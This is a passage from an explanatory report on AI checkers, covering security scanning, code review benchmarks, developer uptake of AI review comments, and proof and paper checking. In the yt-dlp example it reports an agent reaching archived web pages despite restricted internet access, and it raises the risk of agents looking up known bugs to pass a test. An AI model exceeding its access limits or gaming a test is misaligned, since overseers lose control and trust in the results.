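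The playbooks explain only part of the difference. With an empty playbook, GLM-5.1 found 36 of the known vulnerabilities, and 12 of 27 sampled findings were false, almost the same rate as with the sweeping playbook. GPT-5.4 with an empty playbook found only six, and five of 17 sampled findings were false. The strict playbook therefore improved both recall and precision. Changing only how much evidence a checker needs before it reports a finding trades one for the other, but a better search method can improve both.

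Two smaller Qwen models each ran both playbooks, which makes for a fairer comparison. With the sweeping playbook, the weaker model found 17 known vulnerabilities, against seven with the strict one, but a larger share of its sampled findings was false (17 of 26, against 8 of 18). The stronger model found 24 with the sweeping playbook and 19 with the strict one, with similar shares of false findings (7 of 27 and 6 of 21), but its sweeping list was more than three times as long, so it would contain more false alarms in total.

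#### What the 11.3% measures

In the study's most prominent result, the sweeping playbook scored 11.3% and Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial scanner, scored 9.2%. These figures measure recall on one known vulnerability per case, though Help Net Security's *A $1,400 experiment in AI security auditing outperformed OpenAI’s Codex Security* describes them more loosely as the rate at which each found real vulnerabilities. An agent that missed the known vulnerability but found a different real one got no credit. In one such case, the other flaw matched an advisory published after the researchers had collected their test cases.

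The percentages correspond to 42 and 34 vulnerabilities, a gap that could well be due to chance. The two systems also use different models and software, so the comparison cannot show how much the playbook contributed. The difference in the number of findings is much clearer. Codex Security reported 1,601, and GLM-5.1 with the sweeping playbook reported 645. The AI judge rated 194 of Codex Security's findings and 412 of GLM-5.1's as high or critical in severity. The human reviewers did not sample Codex Security's findings, so its rate of false alarms is unknown.

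Wang told Help Net Security that combining the two playbooks should improve the search, but the team has not tested this systematically. Until somebody does, the better choice depends on how many findings the user has time to examine. A user with an hour a week would probably do better with the strict list, but one preparing an important release might accept many false alarms to find a few more vulnerabilities.

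### Duplicates and false alarms

A list can also be long because it reports the same flaw many times. The security company Theori had AI agents build 27 small applications and rewrite a larger one, then scanned all 28 with its own product, Xint. Theori's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* gives these figures:

| Stage | Findings left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Raw detections | 8,827 | |
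| After merging duplicates | 513 | 8,314 |
| After verification | 434 | 79 |

Of the 513 distinct findings, 434 passed verification, for a precision of about 85%. Although only 5% of the raw detections remained, nearly all of the reduction came from merging duplicates rather than rejecting false alarms.

Xint merged duplicates automatically, at an average of about 17 detections per distinct finding, so they took people little time. A false alarm usually takes longer because somebody has to work out why it is wrong. However, merging hides a real defect if the tool treats two similar defects as one.

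*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) describes a similar reduction, from 11,150 reports to 1,287 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers ran four AI audits on each application, so many reports would have been duplicates even if all of them had been correct.

Theori's 85% is less certain than it looks. The company says its method proved that each of the 434 flaws was exploitable, and Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* repeats that Theori built exploits to confirm them. In its list of caveats, however, Theori describes the findings as "not exploit-proven" and based on evidence in the code. It also says there that verification removed about 4% of the findings, although 79 out of 513 is 15%. Theori sells the scanner and did the verification itself, so an outside check would be valuable.

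Verification also did not fully settle how serious the flaws were. The largest group, 93 of the 434 findings, were ways to exhaust a server's resources, such as by requesting an unlimited number of records at once. Xint rated most of these as high severity, but Theori advises readers to treat that count as an upper limit, because many of the attacks work only if the application holds a lot of data. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that recognising these flaws requires knowing the system's limits, such as how many requests per second it should handle. Developers often don't record such limits in the code.

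### Filtering the warnings of static analysers

Some triage is a narrow check that models can do well. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on warnings from a static analyser at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. The analyser had already identified a line and a type of bug, so the model only had to decide whether the bug could really occur.

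The researchers used 433 warnings about null pointers, access outside a block of memory, and division by zero. Tencent's reviewers had judged 105 to be real bugs and 328 false alarms. Each warning normally takes a person about ten minutes to check, and a second person rechecks any that the first considers a false alarm.

The models did poorly when asked directly, with accuracies of 0.40 to 0.55. The best method, LLM4PFA, uses static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspect line. The model then examines the surrounding code to decide whether they can all hold at once. For example, if the analyser warned that the label program might divide by a note's length of zero, the model would look for an earlier check that stops blank notes from reaching that line.

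With this method, all four models raised their accuracy to 0.93 or 0.94 and removed between 94% and 98% of the false alarms. Accuracy alone can mislead here because most of the warnings were false. LineVul, an older system tested for comparison, reached 0.76 by dismissing every warning, including all 105 real bugs.

Recall is therefore the more important test of a filter, and it ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, with Claude Opus 4 the highest. Judging by its scores, Claude Opus 4 would have reduced the 433 warnings to about 112, of which 92 were real bugs and 20 were false alarms. At ten minutes per warning, one round of checking would take about 19 hours instead of 72, but the filter would also have discarded about 13 real bugs. GPT-4o would have left about seven false alarms but discarded about 26 real bugs.

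Tencent expects a recall of at least 90%, which none of the models reached with this method. Du and colleagues suggest that a filter could replace one of the two rounds of human checking but not both. They also report that the models' explanations cut the average time a person needs to check a warning from about ten minutes to about three, and that even partly inaccurate explanations helped people find the problem faster. Running the models costs at most 12 cents and takes at most two minutes per warning.

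The test was probably easier than everyday work at Tencent. The researchers left out warnings for which they could not obtain the surrounding code, and most of the remaining warnings concerned short pieces of code. The warnings that every method misjudged came from functions that were on average about 96 lines longer than usual and had 21 more conditions. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle such functions better.

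## Reviewing a code change as a whole

A model that filters warnings is given a line of code and a suspected bug to check. A colleague who reviews a pull request has to decide whether the team should accept the whole change, without being pointed to a particular line or bug.

### What people want from code review

Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched 17 developers and testers at work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Among the programmers, 78% put finding defects in their top three reasons for reviewing code. Just as many chose code improvement, which means making correct code more readable or consistent, and 57% chose finding a better solution.

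Other reasons had more to do with the team than the code. About 38% of the programmers wanted to learn from each other's work, and as many wanted the team to know what was changing. One developer added a whole mailing list as an optional reviewer so that everyone would hear about his change before he made it. Managers also wanted more than one person to understand each part of the program. At the parcel company, the colleague who reviews the delivery-note change learns how the notes reach the label. If a customer complains while the original programmer is on holiday, she'll know where to look. If a machine reviewed the change instead, it could find the buffer overrun, but the company might still have only one person who knows that code.

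The comments fell short of the reasons for making them. Only 14% were about defects, while 29% were about code improvements. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 pointed out logic errors, most of them simple, and only six raised high-level problems. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting but miss security flaws.

Bacchelli and Bird think the cause is that reviewers often don't understand the change well enough. The second-largest group of comments was questions and answers about what a change was for. Nine in ten programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and most said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper.

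AI reviewers seldom ask such questions. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted the opening comments of 278,790 review conversations into Bacchelli and Bird's categories. They used a language model whose labels closely matched a hand-checked sample. Over 95% of the AI agents' comments concerned defects or code improvements. When people reviewed code written by other people, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand the change. The answer to a question such as "why refuse long notes instead of shortening them?" may reveal that nobody had considered the alternative, even though the question reports no defect.

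### How CRBugBench works

Many tests of AI reviewers treat human comments as the correct answers. Yang and colleagues object that human reviewers nitpick and miss things, so a model could lose marks for noticing a bug they overlooked. Each task in their test, CRBugBench (October 2026), is a pull request with one known bug that people confirmed and fixed. The test has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private code bases at one company.

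In half of the public tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the change was merged, and the programmer fixed it. The researchers started with about 1.4 million review threads. They removed comments that were written by bots or had been rejected, took a sample, and had a language model filter out complaints about style, naming and the like.

In the other half, the reviewers missed the bug and somebody reported it later. To trace it to its source, the researchers looked at the lines that the eventual repair changed or deleted, and used the project's history to find the pull request that had last touched most of them. If someone repairs the label program by changing the limit from 64 to 63, the history of that line leads back to the delivery-note change. The method, called SZZ, fails if somebody has reformatted the line in the meantime, because the history then leads to the reformatting.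 A language model checked 1,168 of these matches and rejected 432.

The researchers also examined 40 of the resulting bugs by hand. They judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected with the information available, so a small share of the tasks may be faulty or impossible.

Nobody told the agents that the changes contained bugs. Three language models from different companies voted on whether each finding described the known bug, and their verdicts closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 40 reviews. The main score is recall@5, which counts only the five findings the agent ranked most severe.

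### How much the agents found

These are the scores for some of the models on the public tasks:

| Model | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people found later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |

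A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. All the models did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but Opus 5 still found 64% of them. This may be the most useful figure in the table for a team that already reviews its code, because these bugs were merged and somebody had to fix them later.

The average rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, as Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.6 as the best Claude model. Part of the increase comes from longer reviews, since Opus 5 reported about six findings per change and Opus 4.6 about two. If only the first finding counts, the average rises from 36% to 42%, so most of the improvement is in including the known bug somewhere on the list rather than putting it first.

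#### The drop on private code

Yang and colleagues ran four of the strongest models on the private tasks, where they performed up to 25.5% worse than on the public ones. In the public tasks, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the private ones. To recognise the rest, a reviewer needed knowledge of the project, other files or a test run. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop in performance.

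The researchers think the private code also required specialist knowledge that the models had not learned in training. The models may also have seen some of the public bugs and their repairs during training, which would have raised the public scores, but they cannot have seen the private ones. In either case, a company with a large private code base has reason to expect less than 71.9%.

### Why humans score 50%

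Yang and colleagues report that humans alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent catches 71.9%, and the two together catch 82.1%. But no human took the test. Half of the bugs were ones that reviewers had already caught and half were ones they had missed, so the human score had to be 50%.

If *h* is the share of bugs in the test that human reviewers caught, then

- human score = *h*
- score of Opus 5 = 0.796*h* + 0.642(1 − *h*)
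- combined score = *h* + 0.642(1 − *h*).

When *h* is 0.5, these formulas give the three published figures. If there were 800 bugs that reviewers had caught and 200 that they had missed, humans would score 80%, Opus 5 about 76.5%, and the two together about 93%. The humans would then score higher than the agent, even though nobody had reviewed any code differently.

The researchers split the test equally between the two kinds of bug because they found similar numbers of each while building it. But that balance depends on which bugs people noticed and described clearly enough to pass the filters. The test leaves out bugs that nobody has found, and each of those would lower the true human recall. On the other hand, some reviewers might have caught more if asked to look only for bugs, as a tester would.

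The combined score also assumes that people would review just as carefully with an agent beside them.

### What a list of known bugs leaves out

Like other known-defect tests, CRBugBench gives an agent no credit for a real bug that nobody has noticed before.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had agents search the old code for bugs. The best run found 20.8% of the 2,457. This is far below the scores on CRBugBench, but the agents had to search whole projects averaging 57,000 lines, whereas a typical CRBugBench change adds or removes 189 lines.

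No more than 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a bug on the list, so anyone who treated the list as complete would call more than 90% of the findings false. The researchers asked a panel of language models to check a sample of the findings and demonstrate each bug on the actual code. The panel judged 84% of the unmatched findings to be real bugs. A person also graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. Excluding findings that either had marked inconclusive, the person and the panel agreed on 93%.

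The agents also found a different mix of bugs from the one maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic, bad comparisons and similar local errors made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle some input the code was supposed to support made up 18% of the maintainers' fixes and 8% of the agents' findings.

Machines may be finding bugs that people overlook or don't consider worth fixing. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers, at their current pace, would leave more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents find unfixed for at least ten years. A test based on human fixes sensibly favours bugs that people care about, but the 71.9% recall applies only to those bugs. Recall on all the bugs in the changes could be quite different.

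CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms. When Opus 5 reports six findings and one matches the known bug, the other five could be real bugs, trivial complaints or mistakes. The most cost-effective improvement was a prompt asking for more comprehensive reviews. With Opus 4.8, it raised recall by almost six percentage points and cost by about a tenth. The average review also grew from fewer than three findings to nearly five, but nobody checked how many of the extra findings were correct.

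### Which changes and bugs are hard

Yang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each feature of a task affected an agent's chance of finding the bug when the other features stayed the same. They report each effect as an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it, so an odds ratio of 2 turns a 50% chance (odds of 1) into a 67% chance (odds of 2).

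| Feature of the task | Odds ratio | What a 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bug visible in the changed lines | 2.62 | 72% |
| High or critical severity | 1.91 | 66% |
| More kinds of change in one pull request | 0.80 | 44% |
| Larger change | 0.59 | 37% |
| Bug fix, compared with a new feature | 0.52 | 34% |
| Usability bug, compared with a functional one | 0.45 | 31% |

The ratio for larger changes compares pull requests whose sizes differ by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. A pull request mixes kinds of change if, for example, it alters the program, its tests and its settings together. The researchers suspect that bug fixes are hard because agents focus more on whether the fix works than on what else it might break. The programming language and the size of the code base made no significant difference.

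These are associations, so they do not prove that splitting a large pull request in two would help an agent find the bugs. It seems likely, though, and human reviewers have wanted smaller changes for years.

#### Where humans and agents differ

Human reviewers did better than the agents on maintainability bugs, which make code harder to change later, but worse on severe bugs and reliability bugs.

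The design of the test may account for part of these differences. As with the 50% score, the test counted a bug as caught by humans if it came from the half that reviewers had pointed out. Maintainability problems that reviewers miss may never cause a noticeable failure, and the researchers discarded later reports that described no faulty behaviour, so few of these misses could enter the test. Severe bugs that reviewers miss are much more likely to be reported, which would make humans look worse at catching them. The differences are plausible, but confirming them would require a test in which people and agents review the same changes.

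### How agents overlook a bug in front of them

When agents miss a bug, they have usually opened the file that contains it. Yang and colleagues examined the records of six of the larger models and found that the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported some problem in that file in 80.2%, and identified the known bug in only 56.2%.

Some agents relied on what the programmer had written about the change. In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a code comment and the pull request description both explained what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. The same could happen at the parcel company if the description read "refuses any note too long for the buffer", because a reviewer who accepts that statement has no reason to count the bytes.

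In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it, much as an agent might trust the label program's length test. The researchers found these cases among 20 tasks on which the agents had disagreed, so the cases do not show how common such mistakes are.

Running the code gives an agent evidence that does not depend on the programmer's account. Opus 5 ran the code in 9.7% of its turns, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of Opus 5's runs were still going at turn 35, when most of Sol's had ended. In one task, Opus 5 built a small test project to prove that a required file was missing from the finished program.

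In another task, on the video downloader yt-dlp, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the changed code on some of them. It found that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested. The researchers had restricted internet access, but evidently not completely. An agent with web access might look up a public bug instead of finding it itself, although an AI-assisted audit of the records found no cheating.

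### How developers respond to AI comments

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) analysed 4,335 pull requests at Beko, a home-appliance company, including 1,568 from after the company introduced a review bot based on GPT-4. Programmers had to label each of the bot's comments. They marked 73.8% as "resolved", meaning they had made the suggested change, and 21.3% as "won't fix". The resolved share ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

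The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It rose in two of the three projects but fell by about half in the third. Part of the overall increase may have come from programmers fixing real problems, but the study had no comparison group to rule out other causes. The bot left an average of 3.65 comments per pull request, while the number of human comments barely changed (0.31 before and 0.28 after), so it did not replace the human reviewers.

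Fourteen of 22 practitioners who answered a survey thought the bot had slightly improved code quality. One worried that reviewers would assume the bot had mentioned every problem and stop looking for others.

#### What "resolved" means

The 73.8% may overstate how many suggestions the programmers used. They had to deal with every comment before they could merge, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have marked comments "resolved" without making the change. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites the Beko figure among rates that record a workflow event and need further checking before anyone treats them as evidence that the code was fixed.

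The label can also be wrong in the other direction, when a developer accepts a comment but it stays marked as unresolved. For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 AI review comments from 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. The researchers then read 470 discussions that were still marked as unresolved and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them.

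A stricter measure gives a much lower figure. Zhong and colleagues looked only at comments that proposed replacement code, and counted a suggestion as adopted if the merged code had moved closer to it. Programmers adopted 16.6% of the AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of those from people. The human suggestions may well have been better, but the gap may also reflect the reviewers' authority, since a human reviewer can often refuse to approve a change until the programmer complies.

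#### Why developers turn comments down

In the 470 unresolved discussions, developers most often rejected a comment because they had written the code that way on purpose. They gave this reason in 112 cases, while in 67 the comment was wrong. In 64 of the 112, the code met a project need that the agent could not see. In one example of intended behaviour, an agent objected that an alert took too long to disappear, and the developer replied that it only had to be gone the next time the page loaded.

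These replies resemble the curl team's response to three of the Mythos findings, but they may not be typical. Cynthia and colleagues counted 15,652 unresolved comments, of which only 1,056 had received any reply. Nobody knows why developers didn't reply to the others.

### Is general review a sum of narrow checks?

If general review is a collection of narrow checks, a team could hand it to machines one check at a time. Supporters of this view argue that any objection a reviewer raises can be turned into a question about the change. The worry about door codes becomes "does this change print private information where strangers can read it?" Reviewing well would then mean knowing many such questions and answering each correctly.

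Models already do well when asked the right question, as Anthropic's logic-bug experiment showed. A checklist could also cover many of the bugs that people miss. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) examined 187 bugs reported after changes were merged in 28 open-source projects, and found that mishandled exceptions and missing null checks were common. Human reviewers also seem to discuss design less than they might think, since only six of Microsoft's 78 comments about defects were high-level. A team could write down its design decisions, tell the agent to check changes against them, and add a question whenever a new kind of problem gets past review.

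The argument against this view is that somebody has to choose the questions. The question about door codes is obvious only to someone who has thought about what customers write and where couriers leave parcels. A list long enough to cover every possible concern would make the relevant answers hard to find among the irrelevant ones. Nobody can show by running tests that the list is complete, so deciding whether it covers a particular change requires general review.

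Someone also has to weigh the answers against each other. If the label program shortens long notes, every parcel gets a label, but the courier may not see the floor number. If it rejects them, no note is cut off, but some customers will give up. Separate checks can identify both effects, but not which one the company should prefer. In 19 of the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, developers accepted that the agent had a point but kept their code as a reasonable trade-off. A change can also pass every check and still be a waste of effort, for example if the company plans to stop printing labels next month.

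Code review has purposes besides checking, such as giving the company a second person who understands the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) distinguishes between whether a merged change had any human review and whether anyone other than its author took part. Even a perfect list of findings would not provide that second person. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that the checking itself cannot be divided up. Colleagues could learn about the code in other ways, such as a weekly walk-through.

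Developers already seem to be dividing review work with AI tools. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company where AI tools are widely available. Of the 322 who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Half found review less useful for learning new approaches to coding. Only about 9% of those invited took part, and the results are self-reported impressions.

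The evidence better supports dividing up the search for bugs than dividing up the decision to accept a change. Models may also get better at choosing what to check. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 suggests this, since nobody told either model what to look for. For now, Yang and colleagues would let agents merge code without human review only when a change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm.

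CRBugBench scores whether agents find one known bug, not whether they make the right decision about the change, so it cannot show whether they could safely do more. Testing that decision would require code changes with an agreed right answer, and competent reviewers may disagree because they weigh the same trade-offs differently.

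## Checking proofs, research papers and medical records

Outside software, a checker usually can't run the work to see whether it fails. Mathematicians come closest, because they can translate a proof into a form that a computer can check. A referee can redo a calculation in a research paper, but may have no way to tell what the author left out. A doctor who doubts a sentence in a radiology report may have to go back to the scan.

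### Finding the wrong step in a proof

A proof is valid if every step follows from the assumptions and earlier steps. Most mathematicians write informal proofs, in ordinary language and symbols, and leave out steps that they expect readers to supply. Suppose an author writes "since *ab* = *ac*, we have *b* = *c*". A checker can refute this with one example (*a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = 2), which anyone can confirm in seconds. But if the author writes "clearly, the limit exists" and the checker objects that this is not clear, there may be no counterexample, because the limit may well exist. An expert then has to decide whether the step needs more argument.

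*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether models can find the wrong steps in proofs that other leading models wrote for recent mathematical olympiads, which are competitions for school students. It also counts any step that builds on a mistake as wrong. If the only mistake in a ten-step proof is in step 3, and each later step depends on the one before, all eight steps from 3 to 10 count as wrong. A checker that flags only step 3 has found the original mistake, but its recall (the share of wrong steps it flags) is one in eight.

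*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) therefore also measures how often a checker finds every error in a proof. The researchers have a model rewrite the proof as separate modules and check each one. By that measure, their method only matched the baseline on the 200 proofs in Hard2Verify, but it did better on errors in research papers. Splitting a proof into modules may help more when the proof is long.

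#### Errors that mathematicians made themselves

SPOT, a benchmark introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), contains papers with errors that the authors acknowledged or a retraction notice confirmed. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, selected 26 of its mathematics and computer science papers, which had 29 known errors in equations or proofs. They compared their tool, PAT, with a single run of the model it uses:

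| Checker | Errors found, out of 29 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PAT with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 89.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 16 | 55.2% |

PAT works similarly to the agents that scan code. One agent divides the paper into segments and gives the densest ones the most computing time. Other agents each check one segment, with the whole paper available for reference. A last agent merges their reports and searches the web to check that the cited papers and theorems exist. When checking one paper, Gemini on its own accepted a false claim about a type of mathematical space, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the paper's main theorem.

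The best system in the original SPOT study found 21.1% of the errors, but that study required findings to match the known errors much more exactly, so part of the rise to 89.7% comes from looser scoring. The newer figure is also based on only 29 errors, so each one changes it by more than three percentage points. The retractions are public, and some of them may have been in the model's training data.

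Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the preprint server arXiv would have caught more than half of these errors if it had run one model call on each new paper. That may be true, but they did not measure how many false alarms the check would raise on sound papers. In their example, a model lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, so someone who runs it ten times has to read about 100 claims to find one critical error.

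### Grading whole proofs

Teachers and competition judges need a mark for the whole proof. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a model reads the problem, a correct solution and a candidate's solution, then gives a score on the olympiad scale of 0 to 7. A score of 6 or more is a pass, and the researchers measure how often the model and a human grader agree on who passes. Grading this way is easier than refereeing new mathematics, where nobody has a correct solution to compare with.

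Models also differ in how strict they are. In earlier trials for that test, Gemma gave too much credit and DeepSeek too little, so the researchers combined the votes of three cheap models to offset the biases. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six model configurations mark an undergraduate exam. They added a more lenient marking policy after the models sometimes deducted points harshly and missed valid partial reasoning. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test on university-level proofs, found that leniency varied a good deal between areas of mathematics, so correcting a model's marks by a fixed amount would not be enough.

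Grading proofs is difficult partly because a model can notice a gap without being able to judge how serious it is. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) argues that a grader who cannot solve the problem cannot tell whether a gap needs one more line or is impossible to close. Deciding whether a proof is complete is therefore a narrower check than deciding how many points it deserves, just as finding a bug in curl was easier than rating its severity.

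All these grading tests use human marks as the answer key. In QEDBENCH, two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. This makes the key reliable, but a model scored against it can at most match the experts.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Eight months later, on 6 October 2026, it gave experts far more to review when it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model wrote most of the manuscripts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of computing.

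About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A computer has checked every step of these proofs, but as with lean-zip, this guarantees only the statement written in Lean. For the rest, readers have to trust the model's argument or check it themselves.

One day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. All three were among the manuscripts without Lean proofs, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI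 a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting an outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified results first.

Of the 722 manuscripts, 17 (2.4%) have been withdrawn or revised. thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few mistakes have surfaced. This argument is somewhat convincing for the famous problems, but much less so for manuscripts that hardly anyone has read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, and only seven seemed relevant to him. The summaries alone fill about 40 pages. Another mathematician, Melissa Lee, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of the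 Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs not verified in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

#### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

A Lean proof also does not show that the accompanying paper presents the same argument. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI's timings, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model developed the solution in about 88 hours. Formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long.

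*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match what is written in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The theorem is probably true, but someone who reads the paper to learn why may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

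In October, OpenAI announced that a model had also proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous open problem. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. The physicists said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

### Objective errors in published papers

A research paper's tables should agree with its text, its equations should follow from one another, and its methods should meet the conventions of its field, many of which the author never states. People can often check the first two by redoing a sum or looking up a figure.

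Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, restricted their checker to errors of this kind. One copy of GPT-5 looks for mistakes such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, and a second copy tries to remove the false alarms. The researchers told both to ignore novelty, experimental design and writing quality. They ran the checker on 2,500 published papers from leading AI conferences and a journal, and it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper.

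To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 possible mistakes that the checker flagged in 60 of the papers. They confirmed 263, or 83.2%. One confirmed mistake was a claim that a dataset contained 30 million pairs of items, when it contained about 0.3 million. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them on average over three runs. It did better on mathematics (66.7%) than on wrong cross-references (53.8%), although a person could check a cross-reference without expertise.

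If 83.2% of the 4.66 mistakes flagged per paper are real, the checker finds about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If those are 60% of the total, the average paper has about 6.5. This rough estimate could be well off, because natural mistakes may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

All these papers had passed peer review, so the original reviewers had let these errors through. But most were minor, and reviewers may have seen some and thought them not worth mentioning. The checker also labelled a mistake as substantive if it could change a result or mislead a typical reader. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker labelled 76 substantive and the researchers 86, with 62 in common. They agreed much more closely than curl's maintainers did with Anthropic's scanner, perhaps because the researchers gave the checker the definition they used. The researchers had also built the checker,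 so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the labelling.

### Planted errors and missing information

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through general models and two commercial reviewing tools. In his first version the models found the errors too easily, so he made them subtler, partly by deleting important information. A selection of the results shows how the number of errors caught rose with the number of comments:

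| System | Planted errors caught, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and about seven of them matched a planted error. The other 44 or so might identify real flaws in the original papers or be false alarms. Litvak did not check them, so the test does not measure what share of the comments were correct, which an editor who received them all would probably want to know.

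Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, but combining all the general models raised the total to 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised it to 93. Refine.ink added the most to what the best single model caught, but it cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one psychology paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure and every excluded participant, along with the details of their pre-registration (a plan filed before a study begins). Without these, readers cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. Nothing left in the paper is false or contradictory, so a checker has to know what a psychology paper should include to notice the omission. Litvak believes a careful reviewer would have asked for the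 missing information, but he didn't give the papers to any human reviewers, and busy ones might have missed the same seven errors.

Psychology does not seem unusual. Litvak reports that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also used planted errors, in papers from eight subject areas, and that its best configuration found 71.6% of them. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early experiment in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers.

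Scoring such tests is harder than scoring a test on code, because no program can confirm that two sentences describe the same flaw. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested reviewing systems on withdrawn papers and used a model to compare each review with the author's reason for withdrawing. Inspection of the results showed that systems sometimes identified a real problem but received no credit because it did not exactly match the stated reason. The judging model also had to be chosen carefully, because an alternative was more lenient and sometimes made things up.

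### AI feedback for authors

Authors can quickly judge many of the problems a checker flags in their own paper, because they know what they meant and have the data. Frequent false alarms therefore do less harm when authors use the checker for feedback before submission.

Google offered PAT to authors before the deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC (theory) and ICML (machine learning). It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, using an older model than in the test on SPOT. Jayaram and colleagues received 857 survey responses:

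| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
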